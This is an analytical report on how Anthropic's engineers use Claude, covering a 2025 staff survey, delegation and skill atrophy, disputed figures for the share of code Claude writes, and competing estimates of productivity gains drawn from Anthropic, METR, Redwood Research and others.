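The survey covered 132 engineers and researchers, 68 of whom responded to a notice in the company's Slack channels. The other 64 were among 207 people Anthropic messaged directly, five to ten from each of 20 teams. Anthropic then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. It also used an automated tool to compare 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August 2025.

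Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, puts Anthropic's total staff at 3,000, so the respondents were about 4% of the company, though a larger share of its engineers and researchers.

Who chose to answer probably matters more than how many did. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude, or particular enthusiasm for it, may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also weren't anonymous. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is "Name", so anyone who found Claude useless had to tell Anthropic so under their own name. Both problems probably raised the figures for use and productivity.

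### More use and more output

| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving Claude (survey) | 28%, a year before | 59% |
| Self-reported productivity gain (survey) | 20%, a year before | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per transcript | 9.8, in February | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2, in February | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2, in February | 3.8 |
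| Share of Claude Code use for new features | 14.3%, in February | 36.9% |
| Share of Claude Code use for design or planning | 1.0%, in February | 9.9% |

Staff gave the survey's figures for the year before from memory, and anyone who had joined Anthropic within the year would have been describing a previous job. The earlier figures also cover more tools, because Anthropic asked staff about "Claude/other AI tools" twelve months earlier but only about Claude in the present. Claude's own share of the work may therefore have grown by more than the table suggests.

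The averages are less precise than they look because respondents chose bands instead of giving exact figures. For the share of their work that involved AI, there were five bands, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, so the average depends on the number Anthropic assigned to each. If Anthropic used midpoints, it counted someone who never used AI as using it for 10% of their work. For productivity, 14% of respondents chose the top band, which covered any gain above 100%. Counting each of those gains as 200% instead of 110% would raise the average gain by about 13 percentage points.

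People can also misjudge how much faster AI makes them. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a trial by the research nonprofit METR in which experienced developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer when using them.

One productivity figure in the study comes from company records. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Anthropic says this roughly agrees with the survey. It repeats the figure in a customer announcement, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, but concedes there that pull requests alone are "an incomplete measure" of developers' speed. For example, the number can rise because people are doing more small jobs.

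Staff were doing more small jobs. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and fixes for "papercuts", minor annoyances that nobody had got round to before. Papercut fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. Since Claude was involved in 59% of all work, the additional work was very roughly a sixth of the total.

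This makes the 50% gain harder to interpret, because some of the extra output was work that nobody had thought worth an engineer's time. Some of it may still have been valuable. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. An engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface and told the surprised designers that Claude had done it.

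For most kinds of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. But their answers about time varied widely, and some spent significantly longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or figure out code they hadn't written. One said this happened "when I vibe code myself into a corner". Vibe coding means accepting a model's code without reading it closely.

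The transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic says Claude Code now handles around 20 actions before it needs human input, based on a rise from 9.8 to 21.2. The 21.2 is an average of the longest run of actions in each transcript, so a typical run must have been shorter.

Anthropic's sampling method also shows how use of the tool was divided among tasks, but not how much use there was in total. The share for new features could have grown because people started using other tools for other jobs. Claude Code had only just come out in February, and some of the change since then may come from staff learning how to use it.

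Staff often used Claude without having it write code. In the survey, 55% of respondents used it every day for debugging and 42% for understanding existing code, compared with 37% for new features. On the Security team, 48.9% of Claude Code use was for understanding code, especially its security implications. On the team that does the first stage of training Claude, 54.6% was for new features, which largely meant running extra experiments.

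### Writing no code and delegating fully

Anthropic asked respondents to "Estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". "Your work" covers everything an engineer does, including planning, meetings and reading colleagues' code. The questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate", and Anthropic says some respondents may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight.

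Suppose an engineer spends half the week on code. Claude writes all of it, and the engineer reads every line and sends some back for changes. This engineer writes no code but, under the stricter definition, would say they can fully delegate 0% of their work. If they could safely stop checking a third of the code, their answer would rise to only about 17%, still in the lowest band.

The engineers Amodei quoted at Davos also hadn't fully delegated their coding. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, they let the model write the code and then "edit it". Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* explains the survey result similarly, saying that people can use AI constantly and still delegate little because they keep directing it and reviewing its code.

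The survey had no question about how much code people wrote by hand, so it doesn't show that they had stopped. Most of them probably still wrote some, as several of the interviewees did. That autumn, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote "more like 50%" of the lines merged across the company.

In *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business*, Kahn (2025) reports asking Anthropic whether the study contradicted Amodei's earlier statements about AI writing most of the company's code. A spokesperson replied that the sample was small, that the study had no separate category for "writing code", and that engineers defined full delegation differently. The point about categories is the strongest, because the study can't confirm or refute a claim about who wrote the code without data on it.

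Kahn still called it a "somewhat damning assessment" of Claude's abilities that staff preferred to give it work "where code quality isn't critical". That was a reasonable reading of the August interviews, but the interviewees were talking about earlier models, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 by the time Kahn's article appeared.

Later accounts also changed the 0–20% figure. Shibu writes that workers could delegate "up to 20% of their tasks", and Anthropic's own trends report says that "developers" can fully delegate "only 0-20% of tasks". Both present the most common answer as a limit for everyone. Anthropic said only that more than half chose the lowest band, so nearly half may have chosen a higher one.

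Respondents who wanted to please their employer would have exaggerated what Claude could do alone, which makes the low answers on delegation more believable than the high ones on productivity. But respondents also had some reason to understate it, because their names were on the form and few engineers would have wanted to admit that they submitted code without checking it.

Amodei's argument that AI is speeding up its own development may depend more on how much work people can delegate than on how much they type. If an engineer has to read everything Claude writes, the engineer's reading speed limits how much code gets finished. A faster model can't remove that limit unless its work also needs less checking.

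### What people handed over and what they kept

The effort of checking Claude's work also influenced which tasks people gave it. One interviewee called it "absolutely amazing for everything where validation effort isn't large" compared with the effort of creating the thing. Others gave it parts of a project that were separate from the rest, so that a mistake was less likely to spread. People also often gave it boring work. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

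Staff also gave Claude simple tasks in areas they didn't know well. One employee had little experience with Linux or with Git, a program for tracking changes to code, and let Claude deal with most infrastructure problems. Delegating such tasks can conflict with the preference for work that is easy to check, because it's hard to spot mistakes in a subject you don't know. Some engineers avoided the problem by using Claude only where they had "full understanding of what it's doing".

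A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. The engineer had enough experience to see the danger, but someone using Claude to make up for inexperience might have accepted the idea.

Staff mostly kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. They also reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning. Several said the boundary between the work they kept and the work they gave Claude kept changing. Planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of Claude Code use, which suggests that the boundary had already started to shift.

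One engineer compared learning to trust Claude with learning to trust Google Maps, first on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. The comparison describes the habit well but understates the risk. A driver discovers a bad route the same day, whereas badly designed software may work for months before someone has to change it and finds the problem.

### The paradox of supervision

Some staff worried about losing the ability to make such judgements. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by leaving the coding to Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One interviewee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about".

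The interviews suggest how the skills might fade. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, but learns how the system works along the way. If Claude goes straight to the bug, the person misses that learning. One employee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked Claude instead, and had to ask AI for details they could once recall instantly when talking to teammates.

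The danger is probably greater for people at the start of their careers. One senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew roughly what the answer should look like, which they had learned to judge by doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought a junior engineer would need "a lot of deliberate effort" to keep improving and not just accept whatever the model produced.

Other interviewees weren't worried. One said testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning. Another said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but believed the skills would come back if necessary, adding "I just don't need them anymore!" A third objected to talk of "getting rusty" because it assumes coding will one day return to how it was before Claude 3.5, a model from 2024.

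The last two have a good answer to the worry that engineers will forget how to write code, but not to the paradox, because an engineer who never writes code again may still have to recognise a dangerous design.

Several people compared the change to the arrival of high-level programming languages, which handle jobs that programmers once did by hand, such as managing memory. One engineer pointed out that most programmers then lost a deep understanding of memory, and another was glad to have learned such things but didn't miss doing them. The loss did little harm because the software that translates these languages into machine instructions follows fixed rules, and programmers rarely need to check its output. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff were checking Claude's output all the time. The comparison will fit better if Claude becomes reliable enough that they can stop checking.

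The study can't show whether anyone's skills had declined, because it recorded what people thought about their abilities without testing those abilities. It also doesn't report how many people were worried.

### Colleagues and the craft

One employee now asked far more questions than before but sent 80–90% of them to Claude. Another relied on the team 80% less but called the remaining 20% "crucial". About half of the interviewees said they collaborated with their teams as much as before.

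Some employees were glad not to take up their colleagues' time. Others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. But a senior colleague may notice that a junior is asking the wrong question, or mention something about the company that nobody has written down.

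An unnamed employee quoted in Anthropic's June 2026 paper expressed the same regret, writing that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors" between people. The employee wrote that Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything in return, but that every favour asked of it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

People also disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One person who had been programming for 25 years called the change "the end of an era", because being good at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another missed the "zen flow state" of reorganising code but would "gladly give that up" to get more done. A third had expected to be scared or bored by this point, but realised they had only ever enjoyed what the code let them do.

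Higher productivity and less enjoyable work can go together elsewhere too. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a study in which 84% of respondents reported productivity improvements both at the start and six months later. Over those six months, the share who felt that at least one aspect of their experience as developers had got worse rose from 14% to 27%.

Some of Anthropic's staff were also uneasy about their jobs. One said it felt like coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". Another feared for junior developers but was optimistic about the profession, partly because juniors are often the most eager to learn new technology.

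### From August to Davos

When Anthropic published the study, it warned that models newer than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 might already have changed staff habits, and its later data suggest that they had. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the average number of times staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, again as judged by Claude.

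An engineer who intervenes less during a session can still check Claude's work, for example by leaving it alone for an hour and then reading everything it wrote. Among Claude Code users in general, new users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching for mistakes.

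By January, staff could probably delegate somewhat more than they had said in August, but these figures don't show how much more. Anthropic had also asked them in the survey to predict how much of their work they could fully delegate in August 2026, but it didn't include the answers in its study.

Anthropic did release such predictions from a later survey of about 9,700 Claude users, as The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports. About 18% of users thought AI could already handle at least 60% of their tasks, and far more expected it to do so within a year. This question was looser than the one Anthropic's engineers answered, because AI can handle a task that somebody still has to check.

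## How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write, and how is that counted?

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged into its production codebase, by the company's own count. Most other recent figures are close to 90%, but they include more kinds of code, cover only some teams, or come with no explanation of what was counted.

### The forecast of March 2025

The 90% figure goes back to March 2025, when Amodei told an interviewer that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

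His own company was far below 90% at the time. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude's share of merged code was "in the low single digits" before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The true share may have been a little higher, because people then copied code from chatbots into their editors, and the company's records probably missed some of it.

In September 2025, as the six months in his forecast ran out, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He complained that people thought the forecast had failed because "we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". The next month he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

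Some news outlets left out that qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* applies the figure to the whole company. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* repeated the same quotation in 2026 under a headline that raised the number slightly. But it also quotes Amodei as saying that once Claude wrote 90% of the code, engineers could edit, supervise a group of models, or write "the 10% that's the hardest". So when he made the 90% claim, he still expected some engineers to write code, whereas at Davos he described engineers who had stopped.

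### Greenblatt's objection

That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research disputed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He assumed, charitably in his view, that Amodei had meant Anthropic's own code. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines company-wide, allowing for a minority of teams at around 90%. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts.

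Greenblatt based these estimates on Amodei's remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them. But they show how much the definition mattered in 2025, when Claude's share of Anthropic's code could be 50% or near 90% depending on whether scripts counted.

Greenblatt also excluded the code that models write during training, for instance when they are trained on programming problems. Models write a huge amount of this code, which no engineer would have written, and counting it could push Claude's share towards 100% even though it saved no one any work. He did include code that nobody would previously have bothered to write, as long as it was the kind of code engineers do write.

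That second choice lets Claude's share rise even if engineers write as much by hand as before. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that "the denominator isn't fixed", because people produce more of whatever a tool makes easier to write, such as automated tests. Another had often seen small changes in which the tests, comments and extra error handling ran to five times as many lines as the code that did the work, though they thought the extra lines usually had some value. If a person wrote the code that did the work and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share of that change would be 83%.

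An average can also hide large differences between projects. Another commenter imagined nine simple web apps written entirely by AI and one codebase of valuable algorithms written mostly by hand, for a combined AI share of 90%. This matters for Amodei's argument at Davos because code that trains new models speeds up AI development more than code for a web page does.

Greenblatt also suspected that some of Anthropic's use of Claude was for its own sake. Anthropic's staff have reasons to use Claude as much as possible, to learn what it can do and to test their own product. They may sometimes have it write code they could have written just as quickly themselves.

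A developer with more than twenty years' experience, who had consistently had poor results from AI tools, disagreed that Greenblatt's estimate was too low and called even 50% "way too high". Someone else replied that the AI-written share of their own code had probably passed 50% a few months earlier.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain how it had measured it. He said he would believe a specific claim in a document such as a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's June 2026 paper came close to meeting this request. It gives a measured share and a footnote about what the number includes, though it doesn't mention Greenblatt.

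For merged code, Amodei's forecast almost certainly missed its deadline, since even he gave a range starting at 70% in September. Greenblatt expected it to take nine to fifteen months to reach 90%, or between December 2025 and June 2026. The measured share was above 80% in May, the fourteenth month, and the footnote gives good reasons to think the true share was higher, so Greenblatt's dates look about right. Amodei's forecast, made when the share was close to zero, was probably several months too early.

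If Amodei meant all programmers, he was much further off. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast after six months, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but Claude, like Greenblatt, distinguished the code that a model generates from the code that a company uses.

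### The figures from 2026

In January 2026, a spokesperson told Nolan that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code company-wide. Amodei had given the same range, "70, 80, 90%", four months earlier, before Opus 4.5 came out. Either the share had barely changed or, more likely, Amodei's September range was too high. Nolan doesn't report whether the January range reflects differences between teams, different ways of counting, or uncertainty.

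The best documented figure is more than 80% for May 2026, which covers lines merged to production and which Anthropic took from records. Anthropic's footnote on this figure also mentions its leaders' public estimates of "90% or more", which include scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the leaders' estimate in its headline, while The Next Web used the measured 80%.

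Both numbers could be right. If half of all lines were production code and half were scripts and experiments, and Claude wrote 80% of the first half and all of the second, its overall share would be 90%. An even split is plausible at a company that runs so many experiments. Either way, the two ways of counting differed by only about ten percentage points by then, compared with perhaps forty in Greenblatt's estimates from the previous autumn.

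Later in June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reported that Claude Tag was creating 65% of the product team's code. This lower figure doesn't show a fall in Claude's share, because it covers only one tool. Engineers could have made much of the other 35% with Claude Code, so Claude's total share on that team was probably well above 65%. The announcement also promoted Claude Tag, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic measured the figure. Wu's 65% was a share of pull requests, which can differ a lot from a share of code because one pull request may change two lines and another two thousand.

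The newest figure appears in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which means that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code. The article, published on 27 October, is about Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had filed it the day before.

If LeMagIT's figure refers to merged lines, Claude's share had risen by up to ten points since May. If it includes scripts and experiments, it may just repeat the leaders' estimate from June. "Claude's code" could also mean the code behind the Claude products rather than all the company's code. A precisely defined share in a registration statement would be more reliable than a remark on stage, because a company can be sued over false statements in the filing.

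| Date | Who gave the figure | Claude's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, in June 2026 | low single digits | merged code |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | "many teams" |
| Autumn 2025 | Greenblatt | about 50% | merged lines, estimated |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson | 70% to 90% | whole company, method not given |
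| January 2026 | Spokesperson | about 90% | Claude Code's own code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | lines merged to production |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | all code, including scripts and experiments |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 65% | product team's code made with Claude Tag |
| October 2026 | LeMagIT | 90% | "Claude's code" |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Only the first row and the May 2026 row clearly come from the same measurement. Between those two, Claude's share of merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months.

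### How Anthropic credits a line to Claude

Programs that track changes to code normally record whose account saved each change. When Claude works on an engineer's computer, that may well be the engineer's account. So to measure Claude's share, a company needs other evidence that Claude wrote a line, such as a session log or a label that Claude adds to the change. Anthropic calls its system for this an "attribution pipeline" but doesn't explain how it works.

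Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative, partly because the pipeline "has gaps" and so misses some of the lines Claude wrote. This could happen if an engineer pastes in code from a chat window, or rearranges Claude's draft so much that it no longer matches the log.

The other reason is that the remaining lines include some that nobody typed. Many projects use ordinary programs to generate code from a specification, or to list the exact version of every piece of software the project needs. These files can be very long, and their lines count towards the total merged but not towards Claude's share.

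Suppose, as an invented example, that out of every 100 merged lines, the pipeline credits 80 to Claude, ordinary programs generated 8, Claude wrote another 4 that the pipeline missed, and people typed the remaining 8. Claude would then have written 84 of the 92 lines written by either Claude or a person, which is 91% rather than the pipeline's 80%. Anthropic hasn't published the real breakdown.

Another of its figures suggests that people typed much less than 20%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. If engineers had typed 20% of those lines, they would have been typing 60% more code than in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything without Claude. That's hard to believe when Claude was doing most of the coding. Either Claude's share was well above 80%, or other programs were generating many more lines than before.

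Both reasons in the footnote mean that Claude's real share is higher than the measured one. The footnote doesn't discuss problems that could make the measured share too high. If Claude moves a thousand handwritten lines to a new file, the pipeline might credit it with all thousand. It might also credit Claude with a function that an engineer dictated almost word for word. One of the LessWrong commenters said that Claude Code wrote more than 90% of their code, but described it as "a more heavily automated keyboard" most of the time. Anthropic also doesn't say who gets the credit when an engineer corrects part of a line that Claude drafted.

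The 80% applies only to newly merged lines. Anthropic's codebase still contains lines people wrote in earlier years, so Claude's share of the whole is probably lower.

### From a share of code to a share of engineers

A few productive engineers can raise Claude's share more if they merge much more code than their colleagues. Suppose n engineers leave all their coding to Claude, m engineers write everything by hand, and each of the n engineers merges eight times as many lines as each of the others. Claude's share is then 8n / (8n + m). This equals 80% when m = 2n, which means only one engineer in three has stopped writing code.

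If everyone merges the same number of lines, Claude's share is n / (n + m), and four in five engineers must have stopped writing code. The table shows how that proportion changes with the difference in output.

| Lines merged by an engineer who has stopped writing code, compared with one who hasn't | Engineers who have stopped if Claude writes 80% | Engineers who have stopped if Claude writes 90% |
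|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 90% |
| Twice as many | 67% | 82% |
| Four times as many | 50% | 69% |
| Eight times as many | 33% | 53% |

The eightfold ratio is an assumption. It matches the growth in lines merged per engineer since 2024, but Anthropic hasn't compared the two groups of engineers within the same period. Large differences between the groups are plausible, since Cherny alone merged 259 pull requests in a month.

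The example also assumes that people typed every line Claude didn't write. If people typed only 8 lines in 100, as in the invented breakdown above, the eightfold ratio would mean that about 57% of engineers had stopped writing code.

The 80% figure is consistent with any number of engineers having stopped writing code, from none to all of them. If every engineer left 80% of their code to Claude and typed the rest, nobody would have stopped. But every engineer could have stopped if the remaining lines were all generated by other programs, or written by Claude but not attributed to it by the pipeline. In practice, many engineers probably write some code themselves and leave some to Claude.

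The relevant figure for Amodei's statement at Davos is the 70% to 90% that the spokesperson gave that month. Fewer than one in four engineers would have stopped writing code if the share was 70% and the eightfold ratio applied, but nine in ten would have if the share was 90% and output was equal. Some engineers must have been above the company's average, so a few had plausibly reached 100%, as Cherny said he had. Anthropic hasn't published a count of them, and the share of code Claude writes can't show whether Amodei was describing a handful of people or most of the engineering staff.

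## Do the engineers get more done?

Anthropic's engineers almost certainly get more done with Claude than without it, but nobody has reliably measured how much more. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. In March, research staff estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. Two outside estimates from that spring and summer put the real gain lower, at about 1.5 and 2.5 times.

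These numbers differ partly because some measure how much code people produce, some measure how much they think they produce, and others measure how much useful work they finish. An engineer who has Claude build a 2,000-line dashboard that nobody uses has produced a lot of code and may feel productive, but hasn't finished any useful work.

### Eight times as much code

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 paper. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8. Most of the increase therefore came after Amodei spoke at Davos in January.

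The paper's introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025, but a later passage compares it with 2024. The two comparisons can't both be exactly right, because output had already risen in 2025. If that year averaged 1.7 times the earlier level, for example, eight times the five-year average would be about nine times the 2024 figure. This discrepancy is small compared with the other problems with counting lines.

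The paper also calls the same figure an average in one place and the output of "the typical engineer" in another. Kwa treats it as an average per contributor, which a few people as prolific as Cherny could raise considerably.

Anthropic itself calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code. Claude may still use more lines than a person would for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4. He doubts that wordiness explains much more. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old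 level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

### Amdahl's law

Even if every extra line were useful, engineers wouldn't be eight times as productive, because writing code is only part of their work. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the gain for a whole job when only one part of it speeds up. If that part used to take a share *p* of the time and is now *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

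1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a job takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code. If Claude makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes half an hour, the job takes six and a half hours, and the engineer works 1.54 times as fast. If the coding takes no time at all, six hours remain and the gain is 1.67 times. No improvement in coding can raise it further.

An engineer can do the same work four times as fast only if at least 75% of the time used to go to tasks that now take none. Few engineers spend that much of the week writing code, so a fourfold gain is possible only if Claude also speeds up other work, such as finding faults and running experiments. It already does some of this, as when it took two hours to trace the crashing training jobs to one setting. Anthropic says Amdahl's law now applies to its own work, because people produce code faster than their colleagues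 can review it.

The law applies to a fixed mix of work, and at Anthropic the mix must have changed. In the ten-hour example, an engineer freed from coding could do 1.67 times as much of everything else and, at the old ratio of code to other work, would produce 1.67 times as much code. To produce eight times as much, engineers would need to turn out nearly five times as much code for each hour of planning, testing and reading, unless Claude has sped up those tasks too. Some of the extra code may be wordier than it needs to be or do small jobs that nobody used to bother with, and some may get less human attention per line.

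### From more code to more research

Kwa tried to estimate how much more an Anthropic researcher gets done with eight times the code. He used a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on more than one input. If code output rises by a factor *M*, and researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, their total output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. Kwa sets *β* at 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable. The square root of 8 is 2.83, so researchers would get 2.83 times as much done. With *β* at 40%, as in the example above, they would get 2.3 times as much done.

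This formula makes an assumption about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about what to try next. Kwa therefore also tried a more general formula in which that can vary:

| How well code can replace other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
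| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers quickly have enough of it and spend the time they save on other things, so they must be coding extremely fast to have produced eight times as much. If it's a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. The results agree so closely partly by luck, because the calculation is least sensitive to this assumption when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

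The result depends much more on whether new lines of code are worth as much as old ones. Kwa gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times when he allows for wordiness and for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code. Researchers may also have Claude write things that are barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one quick check. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

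His own best guess is about 2.5 times. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### The March 2026 poll

Anthropic has also polled its staff about Mythos Preview, which was then available only inside the company. The *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes this informal Slack poll. Anthropic asked them how much more they had produced over the past week than they would have without any AI model. They were to answer quickly and count only core projects that their team would have pursued anyway. The eight possible answers were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, and 20 times or more.

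The 130 replies varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. A geometric mean is found by multiplying the 130 answers together and taking the 130th root, so a few very high answers raise it less than they would an ordinary average. Anthropic's June paper says that the "median respondent" estimated around four times. This is probably a mistake, because four was not one of the options. The median could be four only if exactly half the respondents had chosen three or less and the other half five or more.

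Anthropic doesn't put much weight on the number. Respondents volunteered, and people who hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview were told to skip the poll, which left out those who had tried the model and given up on it. Anthropic says quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable, especially since many staff had moved on to different kinds of work as the models improved. Someone who hasn't worked without AI for a year has to imagine how much they would have done last week without it. In June the company wrote that the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower" than four times, but still found it plausible that many technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. In the August 2025 survey, staff had put the gain at 50%.

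The system card also warns that individual output isn't the same as research progress. Researchers have to test promising ideas in large experiments, which need computing power however quickly someone writes the code. Extra effort may also bring diminishing returns. In April, a month after the poll, Anthropic said AI was still "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work about 1.55 hours for every hour on the clock, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post argues that the 4x figure can't mean four hours of work for every hour on the clock, though that is a natural reading. Its author believes that employees who have thought carefully about the question would also give a figure closer to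 1.5 than to 4.

Both numbers could be honest answers to different questions. If last week's tasks would have taken four weeks without Claude, an employee can fairly answer "four times". But without Claude, the same person would have skipped some of those tasks and done more important ones, so the company would have lost much less than three quarters of the value of that person's work. The poll asked only about projects that would have gone ahead anyway, which was meant to exclude this optional work. But respondents who answered quickly may not have made the distinction, and an essential project can still contain optional tasks.

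### Developers who thought they were faster

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. As Willison describes it, they worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

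This result shows that confident, skilled people can badly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. But the developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now dated, and some had little experience with AI tools. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude slows anyone down in 2026, or justify subtracting 40 points from the estimates of Anthropic's staff.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that people willing to work without AI had become hard to find. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

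For the tasks that remained, the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. It was also hard to time developers who ran several agents at once, and it would be even harder to time someone like Cherny, who runs 15 sessions.

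METR has since looked for other methods. In one study, METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate that seven of its own technical staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on tasks where they used Claude Code in January 2026. The study's author thinks their real productivity rose by substantially less, because people give Claude the tasks it does quickly, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

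In a larger survey between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, mostly from outside METR, how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would mean about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. That is close to Kwa's range, though the people METR surveyed may be quite different from Anthropic's staff.

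Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR recommends that AI companies also ask managers, who may judge the value of their employees' work more soberly than the employees do. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and framing.

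### Four years of work that nobody would have done

Anthropic's most striking example of finished work is from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work.

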